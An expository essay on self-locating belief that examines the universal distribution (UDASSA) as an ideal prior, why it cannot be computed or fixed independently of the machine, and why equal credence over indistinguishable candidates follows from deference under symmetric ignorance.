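# Choosing self-locating credences when the ideal prior cannot be computed

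## What self-locating credence is, and the ideal prior proposed for it

A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about who, where or when one is, given a description of the world. Such beliefs raise a distinct problem because a person can know everything about the world and still not know who, where or when she is. Suppose someone wakes in one of ten identical rooms. The doors are numbered 1 to 10 on the outside, and in every room a person is waking with the same memories, the same body and the same view of a white wall. She knows all this but does not know which of the ten people she is.

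This differs from ordinary ignorance. If there were one sleeper and nine empty rooms, the world could be any of ten ways, and she could learn where she was from a complete description of it. With ten occupants, the world can be only one way, and a complete description covers all ten people without identifying which one she is. Philosophers use the term *centred world* for a possible world with a particular person and time marked in it. The building has ten centred worlds, which share every fact about the building and differ only in which occupant is marked. A *candidate* is a centred world that fits all the agent's present evidence, and so might be her own position. The woman in the example has ten candidates. If everyone in the building woke in exactly this state on two successive mornings, with no memory of the earlier one, she would have twenty.

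The obvious way for her to divide her credence among the rooms is one tenth each, since nothing she knows favours any room. Some authors hold that there is a deeper standard, which may give a different answer. This standard is the *ideal prior*, the probability assignment that an agent would use if she had no limits on computation. They usually take it to be the universal distribution, which comes from algorithmic information theory. That theory measures the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

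### A machine that reads random symbols

The construction starts from a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) gives such a machine an input tape with three possible symbols: 0, 1 and a comma. Each time the machine reaches a new square of the tape, a random draw fills the square with one of these symbols, each with probability 1/3. The machine runs what it has read as a program and, if it halts, outputs a string of symbols. The universal distribution gives each string the probability that this procedure produces it.

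A particular program of length L turns up with probability (1/3)^L, so the probability of a string s is a sum:

P(s) = the sum of (1/3)^(length of p) over all programs p that output s and halt.

The machine stops reading once it halts, so no halting program is the beginning of another. The probabilities of all halting programs therefore add up to at most 1. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) uses the same idea with a two-symbol alphabet, so each extra symbol divides a program's probability by 2 instead of 3. It also counts programs whose output begins with s, whether or not they halt.

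Short programs dominate the sum, even though long ones are far more numerous. If a string has only two programs, one of five symbols and one of nine, the shorter is 3^4 = 81 times as probable and supplies 81/82 of the total. By a result that Schmidhuber cites as the coding theorem, the probability of guessing any program for a string exceeds the probability of guessing one of its shortest programs by no more than a constant factor. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, sketches the reason: if a string had a great many long programs, their abundance would make a short one possible. Strings with short programs, such as a million zeros or the first million binary digits of pi, therefore get a high probability. A record of a thousand coin tosses gets a very low one, because there is generally no better way to produce it than to write it out.

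The result depends on which universal machine is used. Any universal machine can imitate any other when given a fixed translating program, so the probabilities that two machines assign to the same string differ by at most a constant factor, which is the same for all strings. This factor matters little with large amounts of data, but it can matter a good deal to someone comparing ten rooms, since a translating program of only three symbols allows a factor of 27. Müller accepts this and counts as predictions of his theory only those that hold on every universal machine.

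### Applying the distribution to observers

Hutter treats an observer's whole experience as a single string of bits that grows with time, like the file a robot's camera records. For a human, the string could be the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves. The question is then which programs produce the string.

One program simply lists the bits and is about as long as the data. Hutter instead uses a pair of programs. The first, q, generates a universe. The second, s, called the *locating program*, takes that universe as input and extracts what one observer in it perceives. Each pair is a theory, and Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length among those that reproduce the observer's data so far.

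If the location did not count towards a theory's length, the shortest theory could be one that predicts nothing. Hutter's extreme case is the sequence made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A tiny program generates it, and every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete record of our universe. To predict anything with it, one must also state where in the sequence our universe sits, which takes about as many digits as the record itself. Counting the location therefore changes the theory from the shortest to the longest.

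In less extravagant worlds, specifying an observer's location adds little to the program's length. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to single out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more to pick the Earth among eight planets, and 33 to pick one person among 7 billion, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that known physics would fill a program of about 20,000 bytes, and perhaps a tenth of that in its shortest form, so the location takes up less than one per cent of the whole. But on a two-symbol machine each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a difference of only ten bits between two people's locating programs would make one of them about a thousand times as probable as the other.

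UDASSA is a proposal to use the universal distribution as a prior over *observer-moments*, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. An observer-moment gets a higher probability if a shorter program can produce its data.

The universal distribution alone does not determine the woman's credence in each of the ten rooms. It ranges over strings of observations, and all ten occupants have the same string, D, so a single number covers them all. Getting her credences requires sorting the programs that output D by the person they locate. The programs in the room 1 group simulate the building and extract the data of the person in room 1, and likewise for the other rooms. Her credence in room 7 is then the weight of the room 7 group divided by the combined weight of all ten groups. Programs that print D without locating anybody are excluded because she already takes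 herself to be in the building.

The universal distribution distinguishes two programs with the same output only by their length, so sorting them by whose data they fetch is an addition to the mathematics, and someone has to inspect how the programs work to do it. This difficulty arises in Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, which considers a person who cannot tell several awakenings apart. The theory gives the measure of the shared experience but doesn't determine which awakening it belongs to. Rice suggests changing the case so that part of her brain stores an index number she cannot consciously consult. The strings then differ, and each has its own probability. This works for duplicates with a hidden physical difference, but exact duplicates still require the sorting.

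The distribution was made for prediction, so if the woman is about to open her door and read the number on it, the distribution directly gives the probability of each continuation of D. She may still want to know where she is if the door stays shut, but the distribution doesn't answer that directly, because there is no continuation to predict.

### Does the program divide into a world and a location?

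The grouping assumes that the programs that matter simulate a world and then locate someone in it. In *Summary of UDASSA*, the programmer Hal Finney says he strongly suspects that the programs that contribute most to observers like us work this way. His reason is that the code for a universe and the code for a selection rule can both be short compared with a program that has one observer's data built in.

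That is plausible, but it compares only two options. There are endless ways to compress a long string, and nobody has surveyed them. Even if simulating and locating gives a shorter description than listing, another method could give a still shorter one.

An argument from the reliability of the universal distribution is no more convincing. The argument is that we are observers in an external world and prediction with the distribution converges on the truth, so the programs with the most weight in it must contain that world and our place in it. This is largely circular, because someone who doubts that those programs contain a world at all has no reason to grant that the distribution converges on the truth about this point.

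Finney's suspicion can also mean two things. It may mean that the machine first builds a world in its working memory and then copies one observer's data to the output. Or it may mean that the program itself has one stretch of symbols for the world and a separate stretch for the location. A program could make the machine work in those two steps even if the same symbols served both purposes, and one would expect the shortest program to share symbols in this way.

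Suppose, for example, that the code for the world is a string w. An instruction to go to the position whose coordinate is w can be very short, since w is already on the tape. An observer at that position would get a much higher weight than her neighbours for reasons unrelated to her. The claim about the machine's behaviour is the safer of the two. But comparing observers by the length of their locating programs alone also requires the claim about the written program, because the code for the world stays fixed across locations only if that claim is true.

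### The numbered-rooms model

If we grant both claims, we can state a toy version of the ideal prior. In this version, every relevant program consists of a code for the building, an instruction to output the data of the person in the room with the following number, that number in binary, and an end marker. Everything except the number is the same for all ten occupants, so it cancels out when we compare them. On a machine with three input symbols, each binary digit multiplies the probability by 1/3, so a room whose number has L binary digits gets weight 3^(-L).

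In binary, room 1's number has one digit and room 10's has four (1010), so room 1 gets 3^3 = 27 times the weight of room 10. The ten weights add up to 60/81, and dividing each by that total turns them into credences.

| Room | Binary digits | Weight of each room | Credence in each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 45% |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1/9 | 15% |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 1/27 | 5% |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 1/81 | about 1.7% |

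On this model, the woman's credence that she is in room 1 should be nearly 1/2. The credences fall in steps, with rooms 2 and 3 equal and room 4 given a third of the weight of room 3. They also depend on how the rooms are labeled. If the builder had numbered the rooms from 0 to 9, the first two would have had equal weights, even though nothing the occupants could notice would have changed.

The door numbers stand in for whatever feature the shortest locating program would really use, which makes some observers easier to specify than others. Rice's page gives a less artificial example. Two people alive on Earth today share the same physical laws, so their programs differ only in the part that finds them. If one of them is closer to some natural origin of coordinates, she may need fewer bits. Each bit saved doubles her measure, although her life feels no more real than the other person's.

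A locating program can give everybody the same weight. Hutter's figure of 33 bits per person is the length needed to give everybody on Earth an index of the same length, which would make their weights equal. The weights in the numbered-rooms model are unequal because it lets small numbers have short codes.

### Two standard rules, and the history of the proposal

The better-known rules for self-locating belief weight all candidates within a world equally. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), an agent reasons as if she were drawn at random from the actual observers in her reference class, which are those she counts as her own kind. In the ten-room case, this gives her a credence of one tenth in each room. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she weights each possible world by the number of candidates it contains. If a fair coin had decided whether one room or all ten were occupied,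 SIA would make ten occupants ten times as probable as one.

UDASSA developed partly in response to this literature. Ray Solomonoff had introduced the universal distribution in 1964 as a tool for prediction. Schmidhuber applied it to cosmology, asking whether a short program runs our universe. His strings represent histories of universes and don't single out an observer. In January 1998, Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people to join a mailing list on the idea that all possible universes exist. He listed Schmidhuber's paper among the starting points, alongside work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed SSA. That June, Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, suggested as one of several possibilities that finite binary strings represent observer-instants instead of histories of universes, and that the probability of each is proportional to its universal prior.

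The approach was attractive partly because it might not need a reference class. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, called the choice of a reference class a serious problem and wondered whether one could use a theory of everything without reasoning from one's own existence as an observer. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, described the view as a combination of the universal distribution (UD) and the "absolute self-selection assumption" (ASSA), on which one should think of one's present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments. Finney regarded the distribution as the important part. He was content with the loose principle that one is more likely to be an information pattern of high measure, though he admitted that this principle seems to allow for being a table or the number 3.

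Hutter approached observer localization from physics. His "universal self-sampling assumption" assigns equal prior probability to being in the universe generated by each program up to a given length, then lets that length grow without limit. It also treats one's location within the universe as random. He stresses that every location is included, whether or not anything there is alive, so nobody has to define an observer in advance; locations are selected by conditioning on the data. From this he derives a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories. But the derivation assumes observers who perceive their entire universe, so it doesn't apply to the choice among ten people who each see one white wall.

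Paul Christiano reached the same idea as Dai in 2011, apparently independently. A later note on his post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* acknowledges that Dai had the idea first. By then Dai had abandoned it. In a comment to Christiano, reproduced on Rice's page, Dai said it had been his main approach to anthropic reasoning until he gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT selects the policy that would be best overall and, on Rice's reading, does not assign probabilities to where one is. Dai's change of mind shows that UDASSA's originator came to think he could manage without a self-locating prior, though it does not refute UDASSA.

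Müller has since taken the opposite approach, treating the observer's string as fundamental. His theory assumes no external world. It starts from the observer's present state and uses algorithmic probability for the chance of each next state. From this he derives the appearance of a lawful world. He means these probabilities as objective chances that apply to an insect as much as to a physicist, so they are not primarily credences that anyone ought to adopt.

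All these proposals share the practical defect that the ideal prior cannot be computed. Finney grants this, though he thinks approximations are good enough for his purposes, and Schmidhuber points out that no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. So a woman who wakes in one of the ten rooms and accepts the universal distribution as her ideal cannot compute it to learn what credence to give room 7.

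## How much of the ideal prior can be computed

Three separate problems prevent the woman from calculating her credence in room 7. No algorithm can compute the weights of the universal distribution. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, which the theory leaves open. Even if people agreed on a machine, nobody knows the shortest program that locates a real observer. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, raised versions of all three problems and a worry about worlds that the distribution leaves out, but still recommended the proposal.

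### The halting argument

To find the weight of her data D, she has to know which programs output D and halt. If a program halts, running it will eventually show whether it outputs D. But a program still running after a year may halt later or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no general method can determine which.

Suppose such a method existed as a program H that takes the text of any program and correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever". Someone could then write a program C that runs H on C's own text, loops forever if H prints "halts", and halts if H prints "runs forever". Whatever H prints about C is false, so H cannot exist.

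This doesn't show that the weights are uncomputable, because there might be a way to compute the sum without settling each program separately. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) rules this out with a similar construction. It uses the two-symbol version of the distribution, in which M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. If an algorithm could compute M, a program could use it to write a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit whose probability, given the bits so far, is at most 1/2. Each bit would at least halve the weight of the sequence, so after t bits it would be at most 2^(-t).

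But the program that writes this sequence is one of the programs in the sum. If it is 500 bits long, it contributes 2^(-500) to the weight of every initial stretch of the sequence. After 501 bits, the weight would have to be at most 2^(-501) and at least 2^(-500), which is impossible, so no algorithm computes M.

The result concerns methods that work for every string. The woman has only ten rooms, and some program prints her ten credences correct to two decimal places, because for any finite table there is a program that prints it. But she cannot tell this program from the ones that print wrong tables.

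Mathematical proof doesn't reliably supply the missing values either. The clearest results concern *Chaitin's constant*, the probability that a universal machine halts when fed a random program. *Chaitin Phase Transition* (Purcell, Li and Cubitt, 2024) presents a physical model whose behaviour changes at exactly this number, and points out that the standard axioms of set theory can determine only finitely many of the constant's binary digits. For at least one universal machine, those axioms determine none.

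### Adding up the programs found so far

A machine can still approach the weight of D from below. It lists all programs and, at stage s, runs the first s of them for s steps each, then adds up the weights of those that have output D and halted. A program that never halts cannot delay the others, because each program gets a limited number of steps per stage. Every program that outputs D and halts enters the sum at some stage and stays in it, so the sum never falls and converges to the true weight.

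She has no way of knowing how close it has come. Finney wrote that he did not know of any bounds on the accuracy of such approximations. In fact, no computable bound can shrink to zero. If one did, an algorithm could run until the bound fell below one millionth and then report the sum so far. It could do the same for any accuracy and any string, so it would compute the weights, which no algorithm can do.

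Chaitin describes the same procedure for his constant in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, where he runs each program of up to N bits for N seconds. He calls the result "a rather weak kind of convergence", since one never learns how far the approximation still is from the constant. The convergence is also extremely slow. The survey *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) compares the constant with other numbers that a machine can approach from below. Unless such a number is also the halting probability of a universal machine, the error in approximating it eventually becomes negligible compared with the error in approximating Chaitin's constant.

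### Why odds are harder than weights

To locate herself, the woman needs to compare weights, and a comparison is harder to approximate than a single weight. Suppose A and B are two of her candidates, and that she can tell which person each program locates. So far she has found one 12-symbol program for A and one 15-symbol program for B. On the three-symbol machine, these programs give odds of 3^3 = 27 to 1 for A.

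Then a 9-symbol program for B halts. She started it early because it is short, but it took a very long time to finish. B's weight rises from 3^(-15) to 3^(-9) + 3^(-15), and the odds are now about 27 to 1 for B. Neither estimate ever fell, as required, yet the odds changed by a factor of about 730, and nothing in the earlier figures indicated that they would. An 8-symbol program for A could still halt and shift the odds back in A's favor.

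Leike and Hutter prove a general result of this kind for conditional probabilities. The probability that the string y follows x is also a quotient, M(xy)/M(x). A machine can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value, so these probabilities are *limit computable*. But no machine can approach all of them from below.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a shorter proof. If a procedure did approach the universal distribution's predictive probabilities from below, we could use it to build a sequence. We write 1s until the procedure shows that the probability of another 1 has passed 1/2, which must happen because the universal distribution eventually learns any computable pattern. We then write a 0 and repeat these steps forever. A computer can generate this sequence, so the universal distribution's predictions should become right in the long run. Yet they give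 more than half the probability to the wrong symbol infinitely often.

The argument works because an estimate from below never decreases, so once it passes 1/2 it stays above 1/2. An estimate that only converges in the limit can pass 1/2 and later fall back, so passing 1/2 cannot serve as the signal to write the construction's 0. This also makes such estimates hard to use, because, as Sterkenburg notes, a later estimate need not be more accurate than an earlier one.

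The woman cannot avoid quotients, because each of her credences is a quotient. Leike and Hutter found the same loss when they rescaled M into a proper probability distribution. The rescaled version is limit computable, but no machine can approach it from below. They also considered removing all programs that eventually stop producing output. On some universal machines, the remaining weights are not even limit computable.

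In practice, an agent has to stop the search at some point, perhaps by running every program for a million steps and using whatever she has found by then. Sterkenburg objects that any computable stopping rule turns the ideal prior into an ordinary computable method, which can no longer learn every computable pattern. Such time-limited priors may be worth using, but that needs a separate defence.

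### Changing the machine

Suppose someone gave the woman exact weights. They would be the weights for one universal machine, U, and a second machine, V, would give different ones. If the translating program that makes U imitate V has k symbols, and the one for the opposite direction has m, then for every string x:

P_U(x) ≥ 3^(-k) × P_V(x), and P_V(x) ≥ 3^(-m) × P_U(x).

This result, the constant-factor theorem, also applies to the groups of programs that locate one person, provided that a translated program counts as locating the same person as the original.

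Moving from one machine to the other can raise A's weight by a factor of up to 3^m and lower B's by a factor of up to 3^k, so the odds of A against B can change by a factor of up to 3^(k+m). With translators of three symbols each, that is 3^6 = 729, so the odds could be 27 to 1 for A on one machine and 27 to 1 for B on the other. With translators of 100 symbols each, the factor is about 10^95. The actual change may be much smaller than this bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

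For any two fixed machines, a single constant bounds the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a string, whichever string it is. But Sterkenburg observes that if one fixes the string first and then chooses the machines, this ratio "can be literally anything".

We can easily build a machine that does this for room 7 by changing how any universal machine handles its first symbol. If the symbol is a comma, the new machine simulates the building, outputs the data of the person in room 7 and halts. If it is a 0, the machine runs the rest of the tape as the old machine would, and if it is a 1, it loops forever. The new machine is still universal, since any old program works with a 0 in front. But room 7 now has a locating program of one symbol, with weight 1/3. Suppose that in the numbered-rooms model the code for the building and the other shared parts take 20 symbols. Then the woman's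 credence in room 7 rises from 5% on the old machine to nearly 100% on the new one, leaving about two parts in ten billion for the other nine rooms combined.

Such a machine is obviously rigged, but it is hard to justify excluding it. Allowing only simple machines requires a measure of how simple a machine is, and if that measure is program length, it also depends on a choice of machine. Finney worried that a coin might be more likely to land heads according to one machine and tails according to another, when they cannot both be right. He hoped that some machine would one day stand out as the basic one, but admitted that this was relatively unlikely. Sterkenburg adds that an argument for a particular machine would have to go beyond the theory, because the theory's own justification supports all universal machines equally.

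### What evidence can and cannot repair

The usual reply to the dependence on the machine is that data will remove it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the theorem behind this reply. Because the constant-factor theorem holds in both directions, two versions of the distribution agree on which events have probability zero, so their predictions almost surely converge as data comes in. "Almost surely" allows exceptions with total probability zero, and Sterkenburg notes that two versions always fail to converge on some sequences. Neth stresses that two versions can still disagree in the short run, and argues that computable approximations may fail to converge at all.

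For the woman the problem is worse than slow convergence. By Bayes' rule, her odds between A and B after receiving the data D are:

odds after D = odds before D × (probability of D for A / probability of D for B).

A and B are both candidates, so each of them has exactly the data D. The probability of D is therefore 1 for both, and the odds between them don't change. More data of the same kind wouldn't change them either. If all ten occupants had identical memories of forty years, she might learn a great deal about the laws of physics from those memories, but the odds between the rooms would stay the same. Any initial difference between the two machines therefore remains in full.

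An observation helps if it differs from one candidate to another. If she opens the door and reads the number 7, she can rule out nine candidates, and every universal machine then gives the same answer.

Weaker evidence works more gradually. Suppose a faint chime sounds every hour, and the person in A's room hears it nine times out of ten while the person in B's room hears it only once in ten. Each chime she hears multiplies the odds for A by 9. On the two machines from before, the odds started at 27 to 1 for A and 27 to 1 for B. If she hears six chimes in a row, the odds for A become about 14 million to 1 on the first machine and 19,683 to 1 on the second. The odds still differ by a factor of 729, because each chime multiplied both by the same amount. But her credence in A, as against B, is now above 99.99% on either machine, so for most purposes the choice of machine no longer matters.

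That doesn't help if she has to decide while the door is shut and the building is silent. If nothing she ever observes would distinguish A from B, her credences will always depend on the machine.

### The unknown locating program

The numbered-rooms model gave definite credences only because it stipulated which programs count, namely those that pick out a room by writing its number in binary. In a large building, a shorter program often exists. Room 1,048,576 has a 21-digit binary number, a 1 followed by twenty 0s. A program could instead encode "1, then twenty 0s", where writing twenty in binary takes five digits. If the instruction to repeat takes six more symbols, the total is 11 symbols instead of 21. The room's weight is then 3^10 = 59,049 times its weight in the model, while a room whose binary digits have no pattern gets no such increase.

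The pattern in this example is easy to see, but nobody knows which regularities a short program could exploit to locate a person in the actual universe. The best-known figure, Hutter's 111 bits, comes from a scheme that sorts all the stars by date of creation, records the Sun's place in the list, and then does the same for planets and people. The 111 bits cover the places in the lists but not the instructions for making the lists. They also leave out the part of the program that turns a person into a stream of data, although Hutter's definition of a locating program includes that part. He mentions that one could instead give the observer's coordinates in space and time, which would take somewhat more bits.

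This roughness doesn't matter for Hutter's purpose, which is to compare theories whose lengths differ by thousands of bits, but it does matter for comparing two people, where a few bits can decide the odds. Any program that locates a person gives a lower bound on that person's weight, but it doesn't rule out a shorter program. The shortest known program for A may be shorter than the one for B merely because somebody has thought harder about A.

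Finney's example shows that the length of the locating program can also affect which world an observer should believe in. On the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at every quantum event, and each outcome happens in some branch. The program for such a universe can be short, but the locating program has to select a branch. After n two-way splits there are 2^n branches, so selecting one takes n bits, which on a two-symbol machine multiplies the weight by 2^(-n). Finney, who credited the objection to Dai, concluded that a many-worlds universe seems to contribute almost nothing to our measure.

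A single universe with genuine randomness does no better, because its program would have to contain every random outcome. The option with the shortest description is a universe whose apparent randomness comes from a short pseudo-random number generator. Finney saw that his view might therefore commit him to rejecting many-worlds and to thinking that quantum events are predetermined, and he found both consequences unattractive.

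Finney's estimate is probably too pessimistic about many-worlds, because it considers one branch at a time, while the universal distribution adds up the weights of all programs with the same output. Suppose there have been 1,000 splits, and only ten affected an observer's data. The same data then occurs in 2^990 branches. Ignoring the code they share, the programs that locate these branches each have a weight of 2^(-1000), so together they contribute 2^(-10). Only the splits that affect the data count against the theory, including those that determined whether the observer would exist. Finney considered the possibility that the same people appear in most branches and called it bizarre, but a much smaller overlap is enough to change the sum. Nobody knows how many splits matter for a human being, so the size of the penalty is unknown.

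Finney's list also includes *halting oracles*, hypothetical devices that solve the halting problem. The universal distribution gives them probability zero. Dai's thought experiment about them suggests that we should not make the distribution the foundation of everything unless we are certain they cannot exist. More computation would not help, because the ideal prior itself excludes them.

### What the woman can still establish

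She can still compute bounds on the odds, though she cannot make them as tight as she likes. Let a and b be the weights found so far for candidates A and B, and let r be 1 minus the weight of all programs that have halted, whatever their output. Programs that have not yet halted can add at most r to any candidate, so the true odds of A to B lie between a/(b + r) and (a + r)/b.

These limits are usually too wide to be useful. In the example with programs of 12 and 15 symbols, she can be sure that A is ahead only if r is below about 1 in 552,000. If she doesn't know what even one 12-symbol program will do, she can't be sure, because that program might locate B. She can reduce r by proving that particular programs will never halt, which is easy for many simple loops. But the halting argument shows that no method can do this for every program that never halts.

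She can conclude even less because the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Every room has some locating program on every universal machine, so none of the ten credences is zero. But she can design a machine that favours any given room, as the comma did for room 7, so no room is more probable than another on every machine. If she chooses one machine, by convention or for her own reasons, she can write a locating program for each room, which gives a minimum for that room's weight. The room with the highest minimum may still not have the highest weight.

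## Equal credence over a finite list of candidates

The woman may still have to bet on her room even though she cannot calculate the ideal prior's weights. One option is to spread her credence roughly evenly over the ten rooms, while accepting that the ideal prior gives more weight to some of them and that she cannot tell which.

Equal credence is easiest to accept when the rooms differ in many ways. Suppose the doors carry the first ten prime numbers from left to right, the occupants wear larger and larger hats from right to left, and a pigeon sits on every second hat. A short program might find an occupant by prime, hat or pigeon, and each method favours different people. An occupant does not know which method is shortest on a given universal machine, and she doubts that the shortest is any of these. She still believes that some occupants have much more weight than others, but she has no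 reason to think that the person in room 7 is one of those with more.

On this approach she stops trying to calculate with the ideal prior and estimates what it would give her instead.

### Deriving 1/n

Let q_1, ..., q_n be the weights that the ideal prior gives to n candidates in one world, scaled to add up to 1. She doesn't know these weights, but she can have credences about them, such as 30% that q_7 is above one tenth.

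The derivation needs two assumptions. One is *deference*: if she learned the whole list of weights, she would adopt it as her own credences. In symbols,

P(I am candidate i, given that the weights are w_1, ..., w_n) = w_i.

As she has not learned the list, she has to average over the lists she thinks possible:

P(I am candidate i) = the sum of P(the weights are w) × w_i over all lists w = E[q_i],

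where E[q_i] is the expected value of q_i. If she thought there was a 1/4 chance that room 7 had weight 0.45 and a 3/4 chance that it had weight 0.05, her credence in room 7 would be 0.15.

The other assumption, *symmetric ignorance*, is that her opinions about the weights stay the same however one relabels the candidates. If she is 30% confident that q_7 is above one tenth, she is equally confident of this for every other room's weight. If she is 5% confident that room 7 has twice the weight of room 2, she is also 5% confident that room 2 has twice the weight of room 7.

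Swapping the labels i and j leaves her opinions unchanged, so E[q_i] = E[q_j] for every pair. The weights q_1, ..., q_n always add up to 1, so their expected values do too. Each expected value is therefore 1/n.

We can check this with the numbered-rooms model. Suppose she knows that one room has weight 0.45, two have 0.15, four have 0.05 and three have 1/60, but has no idea which room has which. Her expected weight for any room is the average of the ten weights, which is one tenth.

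The proof requires only that the expected values be equal, which is weaker than full symmetry. For instance, she may believe that neighbouring rooms tend to have similar weights, as long as every room still has the same expected weight.

Even the weaker condition can fail. In the plain building with doors numbered 1 to 10, she may suspect that small numbers usually have short codes, and then she should lean somewhat towards room 1. She could reply that for every machine on which room 1 does well, there is another that reads 1 as 10 and 10 as 1. This restores the symmetry only if she has no preference between the two machines, and most people would find the second one contrived. The derivation applies exactly to someone with no such suspicions and approximately to someone whose suspicions are weak. (Computable priors are a way to put partial knowledge of this kind to use.)

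### When averaging an expert's opinions is safe

In the literature on deference, an "expert" need not be a person. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, count objective chances and one's own current evidence as experts, because these too can determine what one ought to believe. The ideal prior fits this usage, except that the woman cannot find out its probabilities.

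The assumption about learning the weights is an instance of *Reflection*, the principle that on learning an expert's opinions, one should adopt them. A weaker version applies to one opinion at a time. Under it, if she learned only that q_7 is 0.15, her credence in room 7 would be 0.15. *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published in 1986) gives an example where the two versions differ. In each of three possible worlds, the expert divides its probability equally between that world and the next, with the first world following the third. Someone who gives each world 1/3 satisfies the weaker version for every proposition. But the expert's complete opinions reveal which world is actual, so on learning them that person should be certain of that world, while the expert gives it only 1/2. The difference doesn't affect the derivation, because either version makes her credence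 in room 7 equal to E[q_7].

A more serious difficulty is that averaging an expert's possible opinions can give the wrong answer. In one example, a clock has no marks and a single hand that jumps once a minute. Given her eyesight, a viewer ought to divide her credence equally between the true minute and the two next to it, whatever the time is. She looks and gives 1/3 each to 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18, so she is certain that the time is one of these three. If it is 12:17, she is right to be certain. If it is 12:16 or 12:18, she ought to have given 1/3 to a minute outside the three (12:15 or 12:19) and only 2/3 to the three together. Her average for the ideal credence in the three minutes is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3, or about 78%, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with her opinion about the clock.

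Averaging fails here because the ideal credence depends on the time, so learning that credence would tell her the time. Dorst and colleagues describe the general problem as one of *modest* experts, which are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. In one of their examples, there are two worlds, a and b, and the rational credence in a is 70% if a is actual but 40% if b is actual. Someone who learns that the rational credence is 70% can infer that a is actual. She should then be certain of a, so she can't follow Reflection, which requires a credence of 70%.

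The ten-room case is different because, on a given universal machine, the weights are mathematical facts about programs and are the same whichever of the ten people she is. She would learn nothing about her room from them beyond what the weights themselves imply. An agent with no limits on computation would already know them, so this expert isn't modest and averaging is safe.

Uncertainty about which machine to use complicates this, because even unlimited computation would not show which machine's prior she should follow. The usual fix is *New Reflection*, which requires her credences, conditional on a certain expert being the right one, to match those the expert would have after taking that fact into account. If the choice of machine has no bearing on who is in which room, taking it into account leaves the room weights unchanged, so she can average over machines as well.

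But New Reflection is too weak to fully capture deference. Dorst and colleagues imagine an expert that gives 80% credence to b when a is actual and 80% to a when b is actual. Someone with 50% credence in each satisfies New Reflection with respect to this expert, even though she knows that it always favors the wrong possibility. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to base any decision on its opinions rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting its estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure.

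That is a demanding test for the ideal prior, because the woman would have to be willing to bet according to weights derived from program lengths. If she thinks a short room number has nothing to do with who she is, she will refuse, and the derivation will not apply to her. She might still favour a credence of one tenth for each candidate because they seem alike, but that would be a separate principle with its own problems.

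Beliefs about one's own position complicate deference to experts. *Expert Deference De Se* points out that a patient should not match her credence in "I am sick" to her doctor's credence in "I am sick", since the doctor's "I" refers to the doctor. *Experts with self-locating beliefs* considers someone who does not know where she is relative to the expert. She can defer to the expert's beliefs about what the world is like, but she cannot use the expert's beliefs about its own position.

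In the ten-room case the woman already knows what the world is like, so an adviser of that kind could tell her nothing new. She has to define the ideal as the credences she would have, in her own room and with her own evidence, if she could compute without limit. Then the "I" in "I am in room 7" refers to her in both her actual credences and the ideal ones.

### What equal credence costs

We can compare equal credence with other guesses using the *logarithmic score*. If someone gave credence p to the room that turns out to be hers, her penalty is log2(1/p) bits. The penalty is 1 bit for a credence of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 3.32 bits for 1/10. It is infinite for a credence of zero, so it is never safe to rule out a candidate on a guess.

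If the numbered-rooms model's weights q_1, ..., q_10 are correct, the expected penalty for credences p_1, ..., p_10 is the sum of q_i × log2(1/p_i).

| Her credences | Expected penalty in bits | Excess over the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 2.499 | 0 |
| One tenth for each room | 3.322 | 0.823 |
| The model's weights in a random order, on average | 4.163 | 1.664 |
| The model's weights in reverse order | 5.405 | 2.906 |

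Equal credence adds about 0.82 bits to her expected penalty, compared with the ideal. Reversing the order, so that room 10 gets 0.45 and room 1 gets 1/60, adds about 2.91 bits, the most of any order. The ideal's expected penalty equals the penalty for a credence of 17.7% in the right room. The equivalent credence is 10% for equal credence and 2.4% for the reversed order.

If she had picked an order at random, she would have lost twice as much on average as by treating the rooms equally, so she would need a good reason to back a particular order. Suppose she were sure that either the model's order or its reverse was correct, and had to commit to one of them or to equal credence. She should then choose the model's order only if she were more than about 72% confident in it.

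She expects no other credences to do better than equal ones. If her ignorance is symmetric, her expected penalty for any credences p_1, ..., p_10 is the plain average of log2(1/p_i) over the ten rooms. Since the p_i must add up to 1, this average is lowest when they are all equal. She doesn't need to know how uneven the ideal's weights are.

If she knows the model's list of weights but not their order, she expects a penalty of 3.322 bits. She expects that learning the order would lower it to 2.499 bits, a reduction of about 0.82 bits.

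These figures depend on the assumption that outcomes should be weighted by the ideal prior. If all ten occupants adopted the model's weights, their unweighted average penalty would be 4.163 bits, against 3.322 if they all used equal credence. Someone who thinks every occupant should count equally will see this as a reason to reject the ideal, and so has no need to estimate it.

### Two states of mind behind the same number

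Two people can each have a credence of one tenth in every room while holding very different opinions about the ideal prior. One may be certain that it weights all the rooms equally. The other may be certain that it puts all its weight on a single room, but have no idea which. Both have an expected weight of one tenth for every room, and both would accept the same bets on the number on the door.

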